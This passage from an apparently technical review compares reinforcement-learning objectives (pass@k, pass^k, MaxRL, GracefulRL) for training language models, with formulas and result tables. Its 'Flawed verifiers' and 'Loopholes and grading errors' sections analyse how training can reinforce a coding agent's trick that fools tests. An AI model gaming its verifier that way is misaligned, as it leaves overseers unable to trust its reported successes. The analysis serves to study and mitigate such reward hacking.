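| Llama, HumanEval | 67.4% → 63.6% | 71.1% → 76.8% | 72.8% → 79.3% |
| Gemma, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% → 26.7% | not reported | 8.2% → 44.5% |
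| Llama, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% → 29.7% | not reported | 8.0% → 43.1% |

With training for k = 8, pass@1 on mathematics and programming was 2 to 4 points lower and pass@16 was 5 to 11 points higher. Small differences in this table aren't reliable. After ordinary training, Llama's HumanEval score rose by only 0.1 points from one attempt to two, then by 1.8 points from two to four. This can't happen if all the scores come from the same attempts, because each extra attempt would add no more than the one before. The scores must come from different samples or different points in training.

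On ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, training for pass@k produced large gains on both scores. Ordinary training had stalled, with Gemma solving only 12% of the training tasks even once, compared with 84% when it trained for k = 8. When a model almost never succeeds, giving its few successes more weight can get learning started, and pass@1 then rises too.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition problems and tested it on five sets of math problems. The model generally did best on a given pass@k when it had trained for that k. They found a similar pattern with a 7-billion-parameter model and on two newer problem sets that couldn't have been in its original training data.

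They argue that this also answers the claim that reinforcement learning doesn't add reasoning ability. In their view, trained models fell behind their base models at large k because they were trained for k = 1. This explanation is plausible but not established, since Zhang and colleagues trained for k of at most 8, while the base models in the earlier study overtook the trained ones at tens or hundreds of attempts.

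### Lower pass@1 without any harm

A model trained for pass@k can have a lower pass@1 than an ordinarily trained one simply because it improved less on easier tasks. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, work out the ideal result of training when there is a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. If a task's original success rate is p₀, its final success rate p* satisfies:

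k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β × log of [p*(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p*))]

The left side is the slope of pass@k. The right side is the cost of increasing the odds of success. As an example, take β = 0.5 and two tasks, one with an original success rate of 1% and one with 50%. Solving the equation gives:

| | Before training | After pass@1 training | After pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on hard task | 1% | 6.9% | 20.4% |
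| Success rate on easier task | 50% | 88.1% | 52.3% |
| Average pass@1 | 25.5% | 47.5% | 36.3% |
| Average pass@8 | 53.7% | 71.9% | 91.8% |

Pass@1 ends up 11 points lower after pass@8 training than after ordinary training, but the model doesn't get worse at either task. Pass@8 gives little extra reward for improving on the easier task, because eight attempts were already almost certain to include a success. Walder and Karkhanis's results on mathematics and programming may have the same explanation, because their comparison is with ordinary training, not with the original models.

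The equation also shows that ordinary training, which doesn't need groups of attempts, has the same ideal outcome as pass@k training if the reward for success on each task is multiplied by k(1 − p*)^(k−1). Matrenok and colleagues use this in a method called KAPPO, which estimates each task's original success rate once, calculates the multiplier, and runs an existing training algorithm with the adjusted rewards. They report that on mathematics and programming, KAPPO matched a method that trains directly on groups of attempts, using only a fraction of the attempts.

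### When hard tasks interfere with easy ones

Pass@1 can also fall below its starting value. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. On a single task, pass@1 and pass@k never conflict, because any change that raises the success rate raises both. But tasks share the model's parameters, so an update for one task can hurt another. Barakat and colleagues call this negative prompt interference.

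Suppose a small update raises the success rate on a hard task from 5% to 6% and lowers it on an easier one from 60% to 57%. Average pass@1 falls by 1 point. But pass@8 rises by 5.4 points on the hard task and falls by only 0.05 points on the easier one, so average pass@8 rises by 2.7 points. Training for pass@8 would therefore reward this update, even though it lowers the pass@1 average that ordinary training maximises.

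Training for pass@k conflicts with pass@1 only if the tasks with low success rates tend to interfere with the rest. If hard and easy tasks need the same skills, giving the hard ones more weight can improve both. Barakat and colleagues prove that when the interfering tasks are all harder than the others, there is a value of k above which training for pass@k lowers pass@1, at least for a small enough update.

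To look for interference in real models, they took 2,000 problems from MATH and kept the ones that a model almost always or almost never solved. For each problem, they estimated whether an update that helped with it would raise or lower the average success rate (pass@1). In both models they tested, updates for the easy problems tended to raise pass@1 and updates for the hard ones tended to lower it. Combined with equal weights, the updates would have raised pass@1, but combined with the weights from pass@k, they would have lowered it.

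These measurements probably exaggerate the conflict in ordinary use. They leave out problems of medium difficulty, which might have favoured both scores, and they cover only the model's final hidden layer.

In a more direct training experiment, Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs, each with 2,000 problems, and tested it on 500 others with 32 attempts per problem. The last column shows how closely the updates for the two scores agree, from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).

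| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Agreement between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Compared with the same model before training, pass@1 fell by 2.4 points and pass@8 rose by 1.7, both clearly more than chance would explain. However, training changed only about 2.6 million added parameters, less than 0.2% of the model's size. A model with more adjustable parameters might improve on hard problems with less damage to its performance on easy ones.

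### Changing k during training

Training for pass@k first and pass@1 afterwards can protect pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model for k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The model ended with about the same pass@1 as one trained for k = 1 throughout, and a higher pass@k for every larger k they tested.

Chen, Qin and colleagues tried the same order on two Qwen2.5 models with logic puzzles, and on ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL-Small with problems that include images. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@k.

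| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | Seed1.5-VL-Small, image problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% / 10.1% | 10.9% / 21.6% | 62.9% / 76.4% |
| pass@1 | 12.9% / 21.3% | 45.2% / 56.0% | 63.7% / 78.9% |
| pass@k | 17.9% / 29.8% | 44.5% / 57.4% | 63.0% / 80.0% |
| pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8% / 40.6% | 46.8% / 57.9% | 64.4% / 80.7% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k training alone beat ordinary training on both scores. For the other two models, it gave a slightly lower pass@1 than ordinary training did, so the claim that pass@k training doesn't harm pass@1 is true only relative to the untrained models. Training for pass@k and then pass@1 gave the best overall scores for all three.

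The large gain for the smaller Qwen model depends heavily on one type of puzzle. Its success rate on cryptographic puzzles was 1% after ordinary training, 14% after pass@k training and 97% after both stages. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 96% on these puzzles with ordinary training alone. Pass@k training seems to have helped the smaller model get past a point where it would otherwise have been stuck, much as it did on ARC-AGI-1. Part of the improvement may also come from the extra training in the second stage.

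Chen, Qin and colleagues also mixed the two objectives in a single run. When few attempts at a task succeeded, they relied mostly on the pass@1 rule, under which the model learns faster. When many succeeded, they relied mostly on the pass@k rule, whose updates then shrink towards zero. The mix scored higher than pass@k training alone on both pass@1 and pass@8. The researchers conclude that too much training on easy problems is a main reason that ordinary training gets stuck.

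### Combining many values of k

Another approach is to train for many values of k at once. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from the logarithm of the success rate, which can be written as an infinite sum:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)^k is 1 minus pass@k, so maximising log p means maximising pass@1, plus half of pass@2, plus a third of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary training keeps only the first term. Their method, MaxRL, keeps the terms up to k = T, where T grows with the number of attempts per task. The slope is then:

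(1 − (1 − p)^T) / p

The method differs from GRPO only in dividing by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. If two attempts in eight succeed, each success has an advantage of +3 and each failure −1, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO.

The next table compares the slopes. Only the ratios within a column matter, because a developer can scale all of a method's updates up or down.

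| Success rate | Ordinary training | pass@8 | Pass@k Training, k = 8 | MaxRL, T = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.5 | 27.9 | 14.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | almost 0 | 0.008 | 1.1 |

MaxRL gives hard tasks more weight, but its slope never falls below 1, so it still rewards improvement on a task the model already solves nine times in ten. Pass@8 training gives almost no reward for that improvement.

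Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the original model. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to do equally well.

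They also trained a much smaller model for up to 50 passes through the same primary-school mathematics problems. GRPO improved faster at first, but MaxRL overtook it on pass@1 after about 30 passes. GRPO's pass@k fell far below the original model's, while MaxRL's stayed above the original model's for much of the training.

These results show that training can raise pass@k without lowering pass@1. However, they come from mathematics problems, mazes and image classification, and Tajwar and colleagues leave agents that act over many turns to future work.

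### Flawed verifiers

If a model finds a trick that fools the verifier, training treats it like any other success.

Whether pass@k training makes this worse should depend on the task. Suppose a coding agent can't solve a task honestly, but passes the tests with a trick in one attempt out of 100. The slope of pass@8 at that success rate is 7.5, so training reinforces the trick 7.5 times as strongly as ordinary training would. If the agent already solves the task honestly half the time, the slope is only 0.06, so training reinforces the trick much less than ordinary training would. The risk is therefore greatest on very hard or impossible tasks with weak tests. More varied attempts also give the model more chances to find a trick.

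Chen, Qin and colleagues tested a related kind of error by giving 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers the reward for a right one. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse as the share of errors rose. But this doesn't show how pass@k training affects cheating, because the errors were random, while a model can learn a trick that works every time.

Pass@k training can also reward lucky guesses on problems with short answers. Suppose a model can do no better than guess among 30 equally likely answers. If it gives the same guess every time, it has a 3.3% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts, compared with 24% if it guesses at random each time. Both strategies have the same pass@1, so only pass@k training favours the random guesses.

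Some of the gains in pass@k on mathematics may therefore come from better-spread guesses, though this is unlikely to explain the gains on HumanEval.

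## What would training for pass^k reward?

Training for pass^k would reward a model for completing a task every time. It would mostly turn tasks that the model usually completes into tasks that it always completes, and it would give almost no reward for progress on tasks that the model usually fails.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on pass^k directly. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that researchers use the score to report results, not to make agents consistent. The training rules below therefore come from the definition of pass^k rather than from a paper. Experiments with related objectives give some idea of what might happen in practice.

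### How much each task counts

As with pass@k, the slope of the score sets how much weight training gives each task, an instance of the general rule in *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The slope of p^k is:

k p^(k−1)

When k is 8, the slope is about 3.8 at p = 0.9, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and less than a millionth at p = 0.1. These are the pass@8 slopes in reverse order. The slope exceeds 1 only for success rates above about 74%, so pass^8 training gives more weight than ordinary training to tasks above that rate and less to tasks below it.

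GRPO in its ideal form also gives extra weight to nearly mastered tasks, but much less selectively. It weights a small gain at p = 0.9 about 1.7 times as heavily as the same gain at p = 0.5, compared with 61 times for pass^8.

Success rates very close to 1 are still hard to raise. In the one-parameter example from the earlier sections, the pass^8 gradient is largest at a success rate of 89%. It is about 22 times smaller at 50% and about 44 times smaller at 99.9%.

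### The reward for each attempt

Suppose the model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Pass^k credits a group of k attempts only if all of them succeed, so a wrong attempt earns nothing. A correct attempt earns credit for each group in which the other k − 1 attempts also succeed. As a share of all possible groups, its reward is:

C(c − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

This is the counterpart of Zhang and colleagues' rule for pass@k, which credits a correct attempt for groups where all the other attempts fail.

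A less noisy version has the same average effect. It gives correct attempts no reward and penalises each wrong attempt by C(c, k − 1) / C(n, k), the fraction of groups in which it is the only failure. The table shows both rules for n = 8 and k = 4.

| Successes in 8 | Basic rule: right / wrong | Sole-failure rule: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01 / 0 | 0 / −0.06 |
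| 6 | 0.14 / 0 | 0 / −0.29 |
| 7 | 0.29 / 0 | 0 / −0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 / none wrong | 0 / none wrong |

Under the basic rule, the model learns nothing from a group with fewer than k successes. With k = 4 and a success rate of 20%, that happens in 94% of groups of eight. Under the sole-failure rule, a group needs at least k − 1 successes and at least one failure.

The two rules differ most when every attempt succeeds. The basic rule then makes all eight outputs more probable, which mostly adds noise, while the sole-failure rule makes no change. Ordinary GRPO makes no change either, although *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) points out that such a group is a sign of reliable completion. Because failures are rare on nearly mastered tasks, training for pass^k would need many attempts on the tasks it weights most heavily.

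### Why training could get stuck

Matrenok and colleagues' equation for the ideal result of pass@k training also works for pass^k if we change the slope to k p^(k−1). The penalty for moving away from the original model stays the same. The next table uses the same two tasks and penalty strength (0.5) as the example in the previous section.

| | Before training | After pass@1 training | After pass^8 training |
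|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on hard task | 1% | 6.9% | 1% |
| Success rate on easier task | 50% | 88.1% | almost 100% |
| Average pass@1 | 25.5% | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| Average pass@8 | 53.7% | 71.9% | 53.9% |
| Average pass^8 | 0.2% | 18% | 50% |

Pass^8 training raises the success rate on the easier task almost to 1 and leaves the rate on the hard task unchanged. It ends with a higher pass@1 than ordinary training, but only because the slope of pass^8 near p = 1 is so steep that the penalty has little effect. With a weaker penalty, ordinary training would reach the same pass@1.

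Real training moves in small steps and might not reach the best outcome. Suppose a task starts with a success rate of 40%. The best outcome for pass^8 is again close to 100%, but training in small steps would stop at about 41%. The slope of pass^8 there is only about 0.015, so the penalty outweighs the gain from improving further, and this remains true until the success rate is above about 69%. Pass@k doesn't have this problem because its curve gets flatter as the success rate rises, which leaves only one place for training to stop.

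Some developers leave out the penalty, so nothing keeps the model's success rate at 41%. But on a task with a 40% success rate, the push to improve is still 76 times weaker than under ordinary training.

### Steady methods over risky ones

On a single task, the method that succeeds more often scores higher on pass^k, just as it does on pass@1. A change that helps some tasks and hurts others can raise one score and lower the other.

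Suppose an update raises the success rate on one task from 90% to 92% and lowers it on another from 30% to 20%. Average pass@1 falls by 4 points, but average pass^8 rises by about 4 points because the second task contributed almost nothing to it. Training for pass^8 would therefore reward this update, even though the model loses a third of its successes on the harder task. Pass@k training can cause the opposite interference, where improving on harder tasks makes the model worse on easier ones.

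Training for pass^k also discourages trying other methods. In the earlier example, one method solves 60% of problems, another solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell which one a problem needs. Always using the first method gives 60% on both pass@1 and pass^8. If the model tries the second method on 10% of attempts, pass@1 falls only to 58%, but pass^8 falls to 26%.

The preference for steady methods is easier to see when attempts are graded instead of marked pass or fail. Suppose one method always gets 0.7, and another gets 1.0 on 80% of attempts and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.8, but its worst grade in four attempts averages 0.41, compared with 0.7 for the first.

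All of this follows from the formula, but how a language model would change its behaviour in response is conjecture. It might learn to check its work, since many failures on nearly mastered tasks are probably slips. It might also stop trying unfamiliar approaches, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that training for consistency may conflict with the exploration a model needs to discover new strategies. The formula doesn't require this loss of variety, though, because a model that uses ten different methods still gets full credit if each one succeeds every time.

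### Loopholes and grading errors

Training for pass^k would especially reward a trick that always fools the verifier. If an agent's honest solutions pass 95% of the time, switching to the trick raises pass@1 by 5 points but pass^8 by 34 points. Pass^8 training would give practically no reinforcement to a trick that works one time in 100 on an otherwise impossible task, whereas pass@8 training would reinforce it strongly. Pass^k training should therefore be less likely to discover a loophole but more likely to settle on one that the model already uses successfully.

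Developers can reduce this risk by checking for cheating before calculating rewards. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) does this for programming agents, giving confirmed hacks a reward of zero and counting them as failures in the group's statistics. Under the sole-failure rule with n = 8 and k = 4, one confirmed hack among seven honest successes would get the largest possible penalty, −0.5.

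Verifiers that reject correct work would also cause trouble. If an agent succeeds on 99% of attempts and the verifier wrongly fails 2% of those successes, about two thirds of the recorded failures are mistakes. Random mistakes mainly add noise, but if the verifier always rejects one legitimate way of doing the task, training will steer the agent away from it.

### Why pass^k doesn't reward safe failure

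Pass^k gives the same failing score to a wrong refund as to asking for help, handing the case to a person or undoing changes. Training for it would therefore give the agent no reason to decline, though it would encourage guessing less than ordinary training does. A guess with a 5% chance of success on each attempt adds 5 points to a task's pass@1 but about four billionths of a point to its pass^8.

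*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for safe failure. A success earns 1, an error earns 0, and a safe fallback earns a value c between 0 and 1. An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p on average, so falling back earns more whenever p is below c.

Ordinary training worked badly with this reward. In one test, a small neural network could either solve a maze or go to a safe square that was much easier to reach. With c = 0.4, both GRPO and a similar algorithm, RLOO, soon produced an agent that always went to the safe square, although every maze had a solution. The same happened with RLOO at every tested value of c from 0.3 up, but at 0.1 the agent stopped using the safe square. Once an agent almost always does the same thing, it rarely tries the alternatives, and the updates that could change its behaviour shrink towards zero.

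Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(chance of no error)

The first term decreases without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so if an agent always falls back, the method keeps pushing it to try again.

This also changes what the ideal agent does. Suppose c is 0.8 and the agent would succeed at a task on 10% of attempts, but can't tell in advance which ones. Under the simple reward, it should never try. An agent that maximises the GracefulRL formula instead tries 22% of the time and makes an error in 20% of all runs. GracefulRL thus allows some errors so that the agent never completely gives up on a task.

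The researchers also trained language models to say "I don't know" on mathematics problems. One model learned five levels of caution, which could be selected in the prompt. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, its most cautious setting had an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 79.1% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. If the other model always gave an answer, it was right about 21% of the time, so the cautious setting was right about 18% of the time and declined to answer about 73% of the time.

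Pass^k would give no credit for replacing all those wrong answers with "I don't know". A company that cares about the difference could also measure the chance that none of k attempts ends in an error. For an agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts, hands over 9% and makes errors on 1%, pass^8 is 43%, but the chance of no error in eight attempts is 92%.

### Risk across attempts and risk across tasks

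Training for pass^k is risk-averse about repeated attempts at the same task. Training that is risk-averse about results across tasks has nearly the opposite effect.

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. It bundles answers to several different questions and adds up their scores, because a single pass or fail gives little information. It then gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles, normal weight to the middle ones and none to the highest-scoring ones. Training for pass^k would instead ignore the problems that are hardest for the model, which tend to be in the lowest-scoring bundles, and would try to perfect problems that are more common in the highest-scoring ones.

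Ren and colleagues report that RiskPO beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. They also argue that RiskPO helps keep the model's output from becoming too uniform. These results are little evidence about pass^k training, even though it and RiskPO are both risk-averse.

A closer relative appears in Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. They maximise the following quantity for each problem, where r is the reward for an attempt and b sets the attitude to risk:

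(1/b) × log(average of e^(br))

This approaches the best reward among the model's possible answers when b is large and positive, and the worst when b is large and negative. Jiang and colleagues wanted more exploration, so they trained only with positive values. A negative value would favour consistency, but less narrowly than pass^8 does.

Pass^2 would also be a less narrow objective, and so would a mirror image of MaxRL that maximised pass^1 plus half of pass^2, a third of pass^3 and so on. The table compares their slopes, calculated from the formulas. Only the ratios within a column matter.

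| Success rate | pass^8 | pass^2 | Mirror of MaxRL, up to k = 16 | Risk-averse, b = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 14.9 | 11.9 |

All three alternatives favour nearly mastered tasks but still give some weight to hard ones. They might raise pass^8 more than training on pass^8 itself. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, MaxRL had a higher pass@16 than a method that optimized pass@16 directly. The researchers suspect that combining many values of k makes better use of each attempt. Nobody seems to have tested whether this also holds for pass^k.

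### Rewarding consistency itself

Abichandani and colleagues trained agents to behave consistently without rewarding success. Their score, Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD), compares two runs that start from the same point in a conversation. At each turn, a language model judges whether the two agents' actions are equivalent, contradictory or something in between. RSD is the expected total disagreement over the rest of the conversation, with later turns counting for less. The researchers trained a small network to predict RSD and used GRPO to reward agents for keeping the predicted value low.

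An agent that always fails in the same way would get a perfect score. Abichandani and colleagues think training didn't produce such agents because they started with competent ones and training made only local changes. Average progress on tasks improved in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and its variability relative to the average fell in seven.

The exception was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on τ²-bench. On one task, its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, so training had probably reinforced failure. Its RSD hardly changed, from 0.873 to 0.875.

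The study offers little evidence about pass^k. Its main models were tested on only eight tasks per benchmark, with eight attempts at each. In some rows pass^3 is higher than pass@1, which is impossible if both scores come from the same attempts and tasks. On τ²-bench, which doesn't have this problem, imitating expert demonstrations raised pass^3 more than RSD training did. The smaller model reached 5.4% with imitation and 3.6% with RSD, and the larger one reached 7.1% with imitation and 3.0% with RSD.

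### Choosing better examples

Better training examples can also make agents more consistent. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's command-line work. They varied how much of each demonstration the model saw, then tested it on Terminal-Bench with eight attempts per task.

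| Tokens kept from each demonstration | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least 6 times | Tasks solved all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 8 | 5 |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 9 | 4 |

Going from 4,096 to 12,288 tokens tripled the number of tasks that the agent solved on every attempt (pass^8), but raised the number it solved at least once (pass@8) by only about a fifth. In 21 of the 33 extra successful attempts, the agent ran into the task's main problem and recovered. The later parts of a demonstration probably contain more examples of recovery.

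Longer demonstrations didn't help further, so Dang and colleagues split the training into two stages. The model first trained on the short opening part of every demonstration, then on the later parts of only those demonstrations whose continuations it already assigned the highest probability. At 16,384 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126 and the number of tasks solved at least six times from 9 to 14. With only half of the long demonstrations, the agent still succeeded 122 times.

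These are small numbers of tasks, but successful attempts also rose on two other benchmarks, from 64 to 73 and from 137 to 155. The method partly resembles pass^k training because its second stage builds on behaviour the model is already inclined to produce, but it selects examples by how probable they are rather than by how often the model succeeds.

*WRIT* (Gu, Han and Zhou, 2026) generates its own examples for customer-service agents. Some tasks require several changes to a database, while others require only one change but a lot of reading first. For example, an agent needs nine lookups to book the fastest flight from either of two airports on either of two days, but only two if the customer names the flight. Some simulated customers reveal information gradually or correct themselves, and others falsely claim that another agent has already approved a request.

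Gu and colleagues keep only conversations that end with the correct database. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 of them outperformed GPT-5.1 (without reasoning) on τ²-bench. A better overall result doesn't by itself show that pass^k improved, but the method could plausibly help because varied customers address a known cause of inconsistency. Keeping only successful conversations doesn't select for consistency, because an agent that succeeds once in ten tries can still supply an example.

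### Breadth first, consistency later

A developer could get around the weaknesses of pass^k training by training first for pass@k or pass@1, until the model completes most tasks fairly often, and then switching to pass^k.

The earlier example of a task with a 40% success rate supports this order. Training for pass^8 from the start leaves that rate at about 41%. Ordinary training with the same penalty raises it to 83%, well above the 69% where pass^8 starts to outweigh the penalty. Switching to pass^8 at that point would take it close to 100%.

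But the switch could also undo earlier progress. Ordinary training raises the success rate on the 1% task to 6.9%. Pass^8 gives practically no reward for keeping that gain, so the penalty would pull the rate back to 1%. A developer could avoid this by measuring the penalty from the model at the end of the first stage, or by keeping some of the ordinary reward.

There is no direct evidence for this plan. In the closest result from reinforcement learning, training for pass@k and then pass@1 worked better than training for either alone in several experiments. Chen, Qin and colleagues describe those two objectives as exploration and exploitation, and pass^k would go further toward exploitation. Dang and colleagues' two stages also improved repeated success, but both used imitation, and the first wasn't designed to widen the range of tasks the agent could solve.
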